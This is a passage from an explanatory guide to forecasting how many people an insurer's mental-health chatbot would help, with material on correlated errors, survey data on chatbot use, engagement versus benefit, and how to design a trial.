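Multiplying is also "especially sensitive to correlated errors", as *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns. If a forecaster wrongly believes that members are keen on AI and so raises every input by a quarter, the chatbot's total almost doubles. If the inputs were perfectly correlated, the combined range would be 6 to 2,140, the same range that came from multiplying the extremes.

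Steps can also move in opposite directions. In the two surveys of young Americans, the share who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice rose from 13.1% to 19.2%, while the share of those users who asked at least monthly fell from 65.5% to 42.8%. Monthly users were therefore 8.6% of all young people in the first survey and 8.2% in the second, or about 3.5 million both times. The newcomers were probably less committed than the early users. A forecaster who multiplied the new reach by the old monthly share would have put monthly users at 12.6% of young people, which is about 50% too high.

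The comparison is rough because each survey probably had fewer than 200 such users, and the later one also asked about feeling stressed, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). The safest adjustment is to take reach and continuing use from the same survey.

People can use a service more without benefiting more. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, randomly assigned 540 adults to Limbic's generative AI app or a digital workbook with the same exercises. People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but their depression and anxiety improved by about the same amount. A forecaster who assumed that each visit was worth the same would have predicted 2.4 times the benefit. Forecasters who raise the share of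 people who continue should lower the benefit per continuing user unless a trial shows otherwise.

#### Benefits by other routes

The formula counts only people who keep using the product, but someone may use a chatbot once, decide to see a therapist and recover. KFF found that 42% of people who had used AI for their mental health later saw a mental health professional, though many of them would have done so anyway.

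Suppose 5% of the 45,000 members who start using an assistant see a therapist only because of it, and 20 in 100 of those recover as a result. That adds 450 recoveries, as many as the whole chatbot programme. If the same number skip therapy because the assistant seems good enough, 450 recoveries are lost. KFF did not ask what people would have done without AI, so nobody knows which effect is larger. A forecaster should give the assistant's effect on therapy use its own line, with a range from negative to positive.

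People who never use a product can also benefit from it. *Scaling* quotes List on a preschool programme where children outside the programme did better after playing with children in it. Similarly, a member whose depression lifts may be easier to live with, but few app trials measure effects on the rest of the household.

#### Products that improve

An old rate may describe a product that no longer exists. In June 2026, KFF reported that 29% of American adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. A forecaster can date each input and replace the oldest first.

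For changes that haven't happened yet, a separate scenario is better than a vague upward adjustment. Suppose a better model raises the share who continue with the chatbot from 20% to 30%, which would give 675 recoveries. If the forecaster gives this a 40% chance, the expected total is 540. Even this is an optimistic estimate, because the workbook trial suggests that some of the extra use would bring no extra recoveries.

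### Name the signs that would change the estimate

The insurer should decide in advance which results would change its forecast. If it invites 5,000 randomly chosen members and 500 start, its 10% estimate holds. If only 100 start, the share is 2%, and the forecast for all 150,000 members falls from 450 recoveries to 90. Records of use after eight weeks would test the 20% estimate in the same way.

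Recoveries across the whole membership are a poor measure of whether the chatbot works. Suppose the insurer offers it to a random half of its members with depression. The forecast implies 225 extra recoveries among those 75,000 people, an increase of 0.3 percentage points in the recovery rate. Differences of 0.2 points between groups of that size are common by chance, so the insurer could easily miss a real benefit.

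A trial among people who have already asked for the chatbot would work better. If a fifth of them continue and 15% of those who continue recover because of it, the group offered the chatbot should have three more recoveries per 100 people than a group that waits for it. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 3,000 people in each group, who could be recruited from 15,000 sign-ups. List recommends planning for scale from the first test, a method called "Option C thinking". The insurer would therefore give participants only the reminders and staff time that the full service will have.
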